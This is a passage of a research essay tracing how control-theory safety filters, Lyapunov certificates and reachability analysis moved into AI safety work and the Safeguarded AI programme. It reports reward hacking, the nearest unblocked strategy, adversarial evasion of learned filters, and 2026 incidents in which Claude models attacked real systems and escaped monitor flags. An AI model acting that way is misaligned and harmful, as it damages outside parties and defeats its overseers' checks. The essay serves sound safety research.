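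Perkins and Barto then moved on. Perkins did postdoctoral work at McGill University and went into bioinformatics, where he now studies subjects such as gene regulation and muscle stem cells. ML Anthology's *Perkins, Theodore J* lists several machine-learning papers from 2002, none from the next six years, and later ones on Markov models. Barto chaired his department from 2007 to 2011 and retired in 2012, according to UMass Amherst's *Andrew G. Barto*. These dates fit the quiet period well. When Perkins left the field, the young method lost its most likely advocate, though the dates don't prove that it would have spread if he had stayed.

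The later teams had more expertise from both fields. Andreas Krause, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, worked on the 2017 paper with Angela Schoellig, who was then at the University of Toronto's aerospace institute. They had already published with Felix Berkenkamp in 2016, on tuning quadrotor controllers safely and on learning regions of attraction. Krause had also co-written a 2012 paper on Gaussian processes that supplied part of the mathematics for the 2017 guarantee.

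Akametalu's thesis committee at Berkeley consisted of the control theorist Claire Tomlin, the RL researcher Pieter Abbeel and the mathematician Lawrence Evans. He thanks them for their expertise in optimal control, RL and partial differential equations, the three subjects that HJ reachability for a learning robot requires. Fisac and colleagues write that their quadrotor paper was partly inspired by a 2012 method by Teodor Moldovan and Abbeel, which let an agent explore only if it was likely to be able to return to where it started.

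Fisac's third interest was value alignment, the problem of getting a robot to learn what a person wants, which he worked on at Berkeley with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and others. Andrea Bajcsy took her doctorate at Berkeley with Dragan and Tomlin as advisers. Fisac and Bajcsy were therefore well placed to propose safety filters for AI systems that talk to people. Two of the three language-model projects in the previous section included researchers who had worked with Tomlin, with Somil Bansal on one and Fisac and Bajcsy on the other.

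This explanation has the best documentary support of the five. The same names recur across papers, fields and decades, and the early work faded when its authors left. The other four explanations could still partly account for this pattern, since talented people and their supervisors choose topics that look promising.

### What was missing in 2002

The design that Perkins and Barto published could not yet handle unknown dynamics. The sources that Berkenkamp and colleagues cite for their own method show how much of the solution came later:

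| Ingredient of the 2017 method | Cited source | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov's theorem | control textbook | 1996 |
| Interpolation of costs between grid points | Davies | 1996 |
| Gaussian processes | machine-learning textbook | 2006 |
| Limit on the information in the measurements | Srinivas, Krause and colleagues | 2012 |
| Lipschitz constants for neural networks | Szegedy and colleagues | 2014 |
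| Region of attraction from a Gaussian process | Berkenkamp and colleagues | 2016 |
| Width of the error band | Chowdhury and Gopalan | 2017 |

The limit on information and the width of the error band matter more than the textbooks' publication dates, which mean little because Gaussian processes are much older than 2006. Both results come from research on a different problem, finding the best option by trial and error when every trial is noisy. The resulting error band is the best-documented difference between 2002 and 2017, at least for the Lyapunov methods.

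Faster computers, by contrast, do not seem to have been decisive for grid-based methods. Perkins and Barto mention that in 2002 the best variable-resolution grids could handle four state variables and, to some degree, five. In 2018, Akametalu still put the limit for reachability at about six, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, which offsets most gains in computing power.

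Deep RL, which trains neural networks by trial and error, made the problem more prominent. Both 2017 papers mention its success at Atari games in their opening paragraphs, and Fisac and colleagues say such results made learning extremely attractive for robotics. But deep RL can't have started the Berkeley work, because Gillula and Tomlin's quadrotor learned to control its altitude in 2012. The first Berkeley paper with Gaussian processes followed in 2014, a year before the journal article on Atari that Berkenkamp and colleagues cite. Deep RL was essential for later methods, such as the neural versions of the safety equation.

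The use of real robots may have been a stronger motive. In 2002 all the tests took place in simulation, but by 2017 several groups had let learning algorithms control real machines with only makeshift protection. Fisac and colleagues point out that one of the usual precautions, having a human pilot take over, is a known cause of accidents. A safety filter is clearly useful to anyone whose learning algorithm might destroy an expensive robot. Robots also became cheaper, which probably helped, but none of these papers gives that as a reason.

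### Pendulums, quadrotors and shared code

The pendulum appears often in this field. Perkins and Barto explain that control researchers have long used it because its equations are short but highly nonlinear. It also has only two state variables, so a control engineer can compute the correct answer on a grid and an RL algorithm can learn the task quickly, which lets researchers in each field check the other's results.

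The three methods can't be ranked by their pendulum results, because the tasks differed. In 2000 the pendulum only had to swing to within a certain angle of upright. In 2002 it also had to come almost to rest there. In 2017 it started near the top, with friction, and only had to avoid falling over.

Small test systems can also hide a method's main weakness. Fisac and colleagues state that they avoided the computational problem by choosing examples with few variables. Controlling a quadrotor's altitude, for example, is easier than it looks.

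Free software libraries must have made Lyapunov and reachability methods easier to try, though any estimate of how many people tried them for that reason would be a guess. In 2000, Perkins and colleagues described their settings in detail (50 overlapping 10-by-10 grids for each action, for example), but anyone who wanted to reuse the method from the report would have had to write the program. Berkenkamp and colleagues later published their Python code, which was built on Google's TensorFlow and on GPflow, a library for Gaussian processes.

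### Grants and meeting places

Every one of these strands depended on public money:

| Work | Funding that the researchers acknowledge |
|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues, 1991 | US National Science Foundation (NSF), Air Force |
| Perkins and colleagues, 2000 | NSF, Air Force, a fellowship programme in cognitive neuroscience |
| Perkins and Barto, 2002 | NSF, a university fellowship |
| Fisac and colleagues, 2017 | NSF, Navy, Air Force, the EU, the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" |
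| Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017 | Swiss and Canadian research councils, Ontario, a joint Max Planck–ETH centre |

Some of this money came from funders who could be patient. Barto recalls in Communications of the ACM's *Federal Funding of Academic Research* that only a basic-research programme could have supported the first project, because its theory was so far from mainstream science. The NSF grants for the first three works carry the code of the agency's division for electrical and communications systems, so NSF's engineers were paying for RL in a computer science department long before most control engineers took an interest in it.

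The quadrotor grants encouraged collaboration more directly. Two came from NSF's programme on cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. Four came from a US military scheme for multidisciplinary university teams. These grants probably made it easier to bring control and machine learning together, but NSF and the Air Force funded work in both fields, so their money alone can't explain the transfer. No organisation devoted to AI safety appears in any of these acknowledgements.

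The early work also had a meeting place, AAAI's 2002 symposium *Safe Learning Agents*. Its programme included Perkins and Barto's Lyapunov method alongside talks on driver assistance, learning in primates, and value alignment between users and agents. The mix of topics looks modern, but this one symposium did not create a lasting community.

Later meetings could draw on more researchers. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote the first version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) for a 2016 workshop at Carnegie Mellon University on safety and control for AI. The paper sets out an agenda for proving that AI systems meet precise requirements. One difficulty it discusses is that a learning system keeps changing, so engineers must either allow for future changes in the proof or repeat the verification as the system learns. Shankar Sastry had also co-written a 2013 paper with Tomlin on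 safe learning-based control.

The annual conference Learning for Dynamics and Control began in 2019, after the main papers on Gaussian processes, the quadrotor framework and the Lyapunov method for CMDPs had come out. It came too late to explain the original transfers, but it gave an existing group of researchers a regular place to meet and may well have helped later work.

The same is true of the largest funding programme aimed specifically at this area, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered $20 million over two years, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy classed its $5 million contribution as work on potential risks from advanced AI. The call for proposals barred both philanthropic funders' employees from taking part in any project.

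The NSF programme's conditions would have been familiar to a control engineer. Applicants had to define safety for the whole system, list the assumptions about the environment that this safety depended on, and explain how they would test it. For the larger grants, of up to $1.5 million, NSF returned proposals without review unless they planned experiments on an actual learning system. Defence against deliberate attackers was out of scope, which limits what the programme can do for language models. According to Federal News Network, the programme is meant to apply safety principles learned from engineering bridges and aeroplanes to software.

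NSF announced 11 first-round awards worth $10.9 million in total. At least three are close relatives of the safety filter:

- Princeton is developing a supervisor that monitors robots such as self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary.
- The universities of Illinois and South Carolina are building "Data-enabled Simplex". Simplex is an older design in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one.
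- The University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley are linking safety monitoring during operation with the design work done beforehand.

Others cover power systems, the detection of unfamiliar data, and generative AI. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a further award, for a project that combines learning with and without a model of the dynamics.

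NSF said it wanted to create a community of researchers who collaborate on designing safe learning systems and proving them safe. In at least one case it paid for a collaboration that already existed. Tucker reports that Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical engineering, leads the Illinois project with a computer scientist from her university and an electrical engineer from South Carolina who was once a postdoc in her laboratory.

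## Who took the methods up

Lyapunov functions and reachability analysis are well established in research on learning robots. Whether they also reached AI safety research depends on how broadly that term is defined. Control methods are easy to find in AI safety in the broad sense, which covers any work that makes AI systems more reliable. Alignment research is narrower and tries to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. An influential agenda from 2016 cites reachability analysis, and a British research programme launched in 2024 planned to use certificates from control theory on a large scale.

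### Robotics and safe learning

By 2024 there was enough work on HJ reachability in RL for Ganai, Gao and Herbert to survey it. Kushwaha and Biron's 2026 review covers Lyapunov and barrier functions. Researchers have also tested the methods outside simulation, on Berkeley's quadrotors, Google's Fetch robot and a Unitree G1 humanoid. These tests don't show that any manufacturer relies on a learned certificate in a product.

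In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) systematically counted papers on AI safety in the broad sense. On November 1, 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and kept 383 after screening.

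Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then mapped which terms tend to appear in the same titles and abstracts. The terms form four clusters, which cover safe RL, supervised learning, adversarial attacks, and people and society. Papers in the safe RL cluster mostly deal with controlling an agent under constraints in an uncertain environment, and they focus on stability, convergence and constraint satisfaction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say this directly mirrors the principles of control theory.

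Only about 10% of the reviewed papers, or roughly 38, present theoretical algorithms with analytical proofs, and Lyapunov functions are one of several proof techniques they use. The algorithms that researchers tested often lack proven guarantees. Unsafe exploration, the problem that Perkins and Barto's method addresses most directly, ranks fifth among the eight types of risk in the review.

The review shows that control-style work is a normal part of AI safety in the broad sense, but not how widely alignment researchers use it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and the online forums where much alignment research appears. The rarest type of risk in their review, "undesirable behavior", includes classic alignment topics such as agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. They also excluded papers whose results apply only to a narrow application, which may have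 removed some robotics papers.

### AI companies

Google is the clearest example of an AI company that developed these methods itself. Its researchers adapted Lyapunov functions to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) in 2018 and put one of the resulting policies on a robot the following year. Apple's 2026 toolkit also borrows from control theory, but it measures how controllable language models are and doesn't enforce safety. Publications are weak evidence of what a company does with its products, so neither example shows that the methods protect a commercial AI system.

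Google Brain, one of the two Google groups behind the 2018 paper, had already helped write a research agenda on AI accidents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Three of the six people who wrote it worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to replace speculation about superintelligence with problems that researchers could test on existing systems. The agenda is one of the 11 influential works from which the 2025 review followed citations.

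### Safe sets without the name

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five problems with a robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets its reward for an absence of visible mess, so it switches off its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** it can't ask people about every object it might throw away.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping strategies, one of which puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
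- **Distributional shift:** it uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Safe exploration is the part of the agenda closest to the methods of control theory. The discussion begins with the usual engineering fix, a hard-coded override. For example, a robot helicopter might climb automatically whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubt that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid could fail.

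A fixed override can also act too late or too early, even when there is only one known failure to prevent. Suppose full thrust slows a helicopter's fall by 5 m/s². At 10 m/s the helicopter needs 10 metres to stop, so if the override starts at 3 metres, it hits the ground at about 8 m/s. At 1 m/s it needs only 10 centimetres, so the same override interferes unnecessarily. Reachability analysis avoids both mistakes because the safe set it computes depends on speed as well as height.

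Three of the agenda's proposals for safer exploration closely resemble parts of a safety filter:

| Proposal from 2016 | Closest method in control | What the proposal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded exploration: let the agent do anything inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable | a safe set with a switching filter | how to compute the region |
| Trusted policy oversight: allow only actions from which a trusted policy can recover, according to a model | a predictive filter with a fallback policy | how to allow for errors in the model |
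| Human oversight: ask a person before a risky action | a filter that hands control to a person | what the agent can safely do while it waits |

Even the examples are similar. Amodei and colleagues illustrate bounded exploration with a quadcopter that may experiment high above the ground because another policy would have time to rescue it. Under trusted policy oversight, it may even dive, as long as it is known to be able to pull out in time. A year later, Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did something very similar when its untrained learner switched off the motors and the filter stopped its fall above the floor.

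The agenda's paragraph on bounded exploration refers to Moldovan and Abbeel's method for returning to the starting point, to H-infinity control (which treats disturbances as an opponent in a game), and to two 2016 papers from the group around Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause. It cites neither of the agenda's two papers on reachability. It does cite work on "regional verification" that Jacob Steinhardt, one of the agenda's six authors, had published with Russ Tedrake in 2012, so at least one of the six had done research in this kind of control theory.

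Claire Tomlin co-wrote both reachability papers, the 1999 one with John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry and the 2005 one, on the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with Ian Mitchell and Alexandre Bayen. Amodei and colleagues cite them elsewhere, first as an analogy for a way to limit side effects. One could penalise a robot for every difference between what happens and what would have happened had it done nothing, but doing nothing can cause harm, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the robot with a policy that is known to be safe but performs poorly, and then improving on that policy. Chow and colleagues' Lyapunov method also starts from a policy of this kind.

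The second use is closer to the Berkeley group's work. Amodei and colleagues suggest reachability analysis as a way to fall back on cautious policies when a system meets unfamiliar conditions. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet combined it with methods for detecting that a model has failed. Fisac and colleagues' 2017 framework combines the two in the online check that made a quadrotor retreat from a fan's wind. Gillula and Tomlin had been updating their disturbance model during flight since 2012, but the agenda's reference list includes neither their work nor Akametalu's. The list also omits Perkins and Barto, and none of its titles mentions Lyapunov.

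The agenda also includes reachability analysis in what it calls machine learning with contracts. Most learned systems come with an implicit promise to work well only if the world looks like their training data, a condition that is hard to check and rarely met. Reachability analysis offers the better promise that a known conservative policy can always bring the system back to a safe region, which is the idea behind a safety filter.

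The people who set this agenda understood reachability analysis, cited two of its main papers and recommended it for more than one problem. But they presented it as a promising direction and did not use any of its theorems, so the agenda isn't an import in the sense of the first section. Their discussion is brief partly by choice, since they call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and refer readers to existing reviews. They also credit engineers of cyber-physical systems with formally verifying the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but note that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

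A single agenda can't represent a whole field, and later contact between the two fields was sometimes quick. The discounted safety equation reached alignment researchers in 2019, the year it was published. One of them, summarising it for colleagues, liked its simplicity, since many deep RL algorithms should need only a one-line change to use it. In his view, constraints had until then been possible only on small systems. He thought the safe policy could guide exploration while another policy learned the task. His reservation was that the method assumes somebody has already specified the constraint. That takes one line of code for a quadrotor, but it would mean listing every vase for the cleaning robot.

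### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose making formal guarantees the centre of AI safety. They argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures and the system might behave differently when it detects a test. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who are well known for warning about the risks of advanced AI that also worry alignment researchers.

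Dalrymple and colleagues say a guaranteed safe system needs three things. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The researchers also want software that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. They point out that switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would not be safe.

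Every part has a counterpart in the Berkeley framework:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Safety filter on a quadrotor |
|---|---|
| World model | dynamics and the range of the disturbance |
| Safety specification | failure set, such as heights below the floor |
| Verifier | computation of the safe set |
| Monitoring during operation | check that new measurements fit the model |
| Backup system | fallback policy |

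The mathematics is also similar. In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, and the proof has to hold for every distribution in the set. HJ reachability is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on a single next state, one for each value of the disturbance. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using such sets to model people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict. In the same year, Bajcsy and Fisac similarly treated a chatbot's user as the disturbance.

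Unlike an ordinary reward, the specification must be one that can be satisfied completely, so that the system gains nothing by going further. A margin function used as a constraint also has this property. Once the car is sure to stop before the wall, the safety requirement is met, and an extra ten metres of clearance makes no difference.

No title in the paper's reference list mentions Lyapunov or Hamilton–Jacobi. The closest works listed are a textbook on verifying and controlling systems that mix software with physical motion, and a paper on finding certificates for dynamical systems. The connection to control again comes through people. Sanjit Seshia, one of the 17, wrote the first version of the agenda for verified AI in 2016 with Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry. Another, Alessandro Abate, co-wrote the paper on certificates and helped develop Fossil, the program that Yarbrough and colleagues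 compared with their own in 2026.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from 0 (no model) to 5 (a guarantee that holds in all possible worlds), and verifiers from 0 to 10. Among the methods in earlier sections, the network that predicted spilled sweets for Bajcsy's robot arm is a trained black-box simulator, which is level 1 for world models. The exact search for violations by Chang and colleagues counts as level 9 for verifiers, but it checks only the equations they gave it, so it does not make up for a weak model.

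A calculation in one of the paper's footnotes shows how quickly a small modelling error can use up a guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives:

| Number of steps | Duration at ten steps per second | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
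|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 37% |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | less than 0.01% |

This is only a lower bound, because most modelling errors don't cause an accident. But to guarantee 95% for a whole day at this rate, ε would have to be about 6 in 100 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

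The third answer is the most convincing. The second is weaker than it looks, because an AI system that wants to cause harm has to predict the consequences of just one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose, in a form that people can audit.

The specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that writing one is routine in controller design, and their example of a self-driving car is close to what control engineers already do. Its specification has a detailed set of driving rules for ordinary conditions and a smaller set that a backup system maintains in unusual ones. But they also discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the user's life, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes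 to be harmful, but then someone would need a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes.

### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple also directed a £59 million programme to put these ideas into practice, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a revised version of a thesis first published that February, sets out the plan. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification. Other AI systems would search for proofs, and a small, trusted program would check them. An AI system could act only within limits that had passed this check. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

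The plan drew directly on control theory. Its list of useful certificates includes barrier certificates, contraction metrics (which show that a system's paths converge) and *reach-avoid supermartingales*. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues used the last of these to prove that a randomly disturbed system reaches its target without failing on the way. These functions suit the programme well because its goal was to limit the probability of harm.

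Dalrymple's sources include the paper by Žikelić and colleagues, Fossil, and a survey of neural Lyapunov, barrier and contraction methods. Sicun Gao, who had worked on the 2019 learner and falsifier, co-wrote the survey. By the test in the first section, this is close to a deliberate import, because the thesis names the control results and the programme was meant to keep their conditions by having a trusted program check every proof. However, it was still a plan and did not itself prove anything.

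The plan for training policies also looks familiar. It has four elements:

- a backup policy takes over when the verifier can't confirm that the main policy is safe;
- a fast verifier runs during operation, so that nobody has to check every possible situation in advance;
- a *shield* removes actions that the verifier would reject, so the policy never tries them in training;
- whenever the verifier finds a failure, the example goes back into the training data.

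The first two make up a safety filter. The third resembles the limits Perkins and Barto placed on the agent's choices, and the fourth is how Chang and colleagues trained their certificates.

The programme aimed to specify more than control theory had. One example is a limit on the probability that an AI controller injures somebody who would not have been hurt if it had done nothing. A failure set can't express this by itself. If a storm cuts off a hospital's electricity, the state of the hospital is the same whether or not the controller could have prevented the outage. The state would have to include a second copy of the world, in which the controller does nothing, so that the two could be compared.

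Dalrymple did not expect companies to adopt all this out of caution alone. He wanted a demonstration in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. An appendix models the choice between mainstream AI and systems with guarantees as a game between two players. In one scenario, the guaranteed systems capture about 17% of the economic value of unrestricted AI for ten years, after which the restriction ends. With future value discounted at 5.33% a year, they retain 66% of the total value:

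0.17 × (1 − 0.595) + 0.595 ≈ 0.66

Here 0.595 is the present value of £1 in ten years. Under the model's assumptions about accidents, cooperation is then a rational choice for each player if the other cooperates too. Dalrymple describes the perception at the time as 30 years of research and only 3% of the value, and under those conditions neither player would want to cooperate. The model has only two players and reduces the whole future to a few numbers, so it is more useful for explaining the programme's strategy than for predicting what companies would do.

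### From power grids to firewalls

The programme changed course in November 2025, when it was about to choose one team for a major machine-learning project to train specialised AI systems to build world models, find proofs and produce verifiable policies. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon acquire most of these abilities anyway. When he told colleagues he would probably not select any of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and they did.

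The money went to the mathematical tools instead. These had been meant mainly for proving that controllers of physical systems are safe, but would now also be used to verify software and hardware and to check the work of groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

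ARIA gives two reasons for the new focus. First, if AI is going to change society sooner, the programme has to produce results sooner, and people can test and improve software much faster than a power grid. Second, AI systems were beginning to carry out long research tasks by themselves, and people would need better ways to check the results. Formal proofs are also attractive as training material for AI because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by exploiting gaps in them.

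The programme stopped the machine-learning project before it started, so it never tested whether certificates from control theory could handle an electricity grid. The decision reflects what the programme's leaders considered urgent and is not evidence that Lyapunov functions or reachability analysis had failed.

The new plan also retained control theory. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 behind the 2024 proposal, had been the programme's technical specialist and was its director by May 2026, the date of the rewritten thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. In it she confirms that £18 million intended for machine learning went to the tools. She makes cybersecurity the first priority but keeps the control of physical systems among the applications. She also considers quick international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

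Certificates have a clearer role in this version. Ammann thinks it may be impossible in practice to write out a proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She sees more promise in training a second network as a certificate, because a certificate is much easier to check than to find. She calls Lyapunov functions "the canonical example" of this idea and wants the new software to store certificates alongside the world models they apply to. When a certificate fails, AI agents would use the counterexample in their next attempt. This is the same process as the learner and falsifier of 2019, except that AI agents replace the single training program.

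The programme runs until the end of 2027. By May 2026 it had committed all its funding for tools but still had money to allocate for applications, so it may yet test a learned certificate on a large physical system.

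## Why alignment research made little use of them

The 2016 agenda on AI accidents recommended reachability analysis, and in 2019 an alignment researcher told colleagues how easily the discounted safety equation fitted into deep RL. Yet little alignment research seems to have built on either before 2024. What alignment researchers wrote in 2019 suggests two reasons. They doubted that anyone could specify what people want, and they feared hostile AI systems more than accidents. A third likely reason, the lack of trustworthy models, was central to later debates. The size of language models and the distance between the two research communities may also have contributed.

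### Stating what must not happen

Someone has to define a failure set before a safety filter can work. In a 2019 interview, a DeepMind researcher compared making AI safe to making software reliable. Programmers often write code that doesn't do what they intended, and for critical systems such as traffic lights they use testing and formal verification to find the errors. He wanted similar tools for machine learning.

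An alignment researcher who summarised the interview liked the analogy but saw a fundamental difference. Mistakes by traffic lights or by a very advanced AI system could do great harm, but an engineer can state what the lights must do, for example never show green to two crossing roads at once, while nobody can state formally what people want from the AI system. The DeepMind researcher agreed that specification was a major challenge and thought that systems might learn the specification.

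This objection applies to specifying everything people want, but a safety filter needs only a description of what must never happen. The operators of a power grid, for example, can list its voltage limits without agreeing on broader human values. Bajcsy and Fisac made this distinction in 2024, between needs and values, and Nora Ammann also makes it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Engineers would list the states that a system must not enter in a given setting and specify good performance separately, which makes the task a reach-avoid problem.

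In a dispute about machines that make DNA, Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. A body has about 36 trillion cells, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann answers that a narrower question is enough. A virus has to get into human cells, so one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of those cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone. The check would err on the side of caution, wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies, but it needs only a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane.

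That is a real improvement on simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm, and a list of forbidden outcomes protects only against the outcomes it includes. As Dickson points out, someone could also use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell.

Gaps in the list matter more when a capable system is searching for ways to achieve a goal. In the same year, the researcher who summarised the interview gave the example of an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and whose overseer blocks every plan that looks harmful. The system may then build a complicated gadget that the overseer doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. A car in front of a wall doesn't have this problem, because there is only one way to hit the wall and the margin function covers it.

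Designers can also learn the failure set from examples, as Bajcsy's group did with pictures of spilled sweets. They then label cases instead of writing a definition, which leaves gaps where examples are missing. Another option is constitutional AI, in which developers train the model on a written list of principles. Bajcsy and Fisac regard it as an early way of giving an AI system explicit rules. Ammann objects that it is unclear how such a constitution affects what the model does, whereas people can inspect a formal specification directly.

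The difficulty of specification is therefore a good reason to doubt that these methods could solve alignment as a whole, but it doesn't justify rejecting them for limited jobs, such as stopping an agent from deleting files.

### Accidents and adversaries

The same researcher made his remark about accidents while discussing a theory from alignment research about *traps*, which are states that permanently reduce what an agent can achieve. An agent that explores freely may fall into a trap, but one that never acts gains nothing. If the best policy earns 2 per step and doing nothing earns 0, the idle agent is 2T behind after T steps. The theory lets the agent hand decisions to an adviser. If the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of making the best choice, some algorithm can make the agent's average loss per step shrink towards zero.

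To a control engineer, the states outside every trap would resemble a safe set, and the adviser would resemble a trusted fallback policy. But the researcher doubted that avoiding traps was the main problem. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and worried much more about a system that did so on purpose, against the people who made it.

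The theorist replied that many deliberate catastrophes also come from ignorance. For instance, an AI system that tampers with its own reward signal lacks the information that the signal no longer reflects what people intended. One can treat such states as traps and let the adviser steer the agent away from them. The researcher agreed that the agent should avoid these states, but thought the main difficulty was giving it the right set of hypotheses.

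Deliberate harm is still a central concern in alignment research. Google DeepMind (2025) lists four areas of risk from very capable AI (misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks) and concentrates on the first two.

The theorem behind safety filters places no conditions on the policy being filtered, so it still applies when the system is hostile. Baheri and Wei's certificate explicitly covers malicious agents. But a hostile system can look for cases where the theorem's other assumptions fail. If a learned filter wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions, it will usually stop an agent that stumbles on dangerous actions at random, but an agent that knows which actions the filter misses can choose them every time.

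A contributor to the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI draws the opposite conclusion from the same threat. He argues that today's engineering standards work well enough in today's environment, but only mathematical proof can provide assurance against a powerful attacker. Proof removes every weakness inside the model, but a capable attacker would then concentrate on whatever the model leaves out.

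### What the 2026 incidents add

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits.

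In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents it then knew about were closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation after further experiments. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The assessment attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, which explained away inconvenient evidence,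 and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they did.

These incidents don't fit either side of the 2019 distinction. When a model keeps attacking despite strong evidence that its target is real, the damage is not simply an accident, but if the model is trying to finish its assigned exercise, it hasn't turned against its makers either. The incidents show that an AI system can do deliberate damage without hostile aims. This strengthens the case for safety filters, which block an action because of where it leads, whatever the system's motives.

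The four incidents provide little evidence about how likely a hostile system is. All of them came from exercises that one outside partner built, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and the harm was far from catastrophic. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A more capable model might conceal its actions even if no current model does.

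The incidents also don't show that a reachability filter would have helped. Anthropic believes that cutting the models off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four, and doing that doesn't require a value function. A proof that the models could harm nobody while disconnected could have been valid, but it wouldn't have applied because they were connected. It would have rested on a false assumption, like the calculation of a driver who overestimates the brakes.

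Isolation is not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A filter for that test would have faced the same specification problem, because it would have needed a definition of which outside systems were off limits.

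The assessment also reports that one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The quadrotor's filter did not have this weakness, because the learner could affect the motion-capture cameras' readings only by flying.

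### Feedback without known dynamics

Every guarantee in control theory depends on some knowledge of the dynamics. Nobody has reliable equations for how a language model will behave, how its users will respond, or how an AI system would change while improving itself. In a 2025 essay, an alignment researcher argued that his colleagues overstated this problem.

He used the analogy of a flight to Mars. No engineer could aim a rocket precisely enough at launch to reach Mars without steering, because small disturbances on the way grow into errors of millions of kilometres. Spacecraft therefore measure and correct their course during the flight. In his view, much of alignment theory treats an AI system's values like the launch angle. It assumes that developers have to get them exactly right at the start, after which the system improves itself and nobody can intervene.

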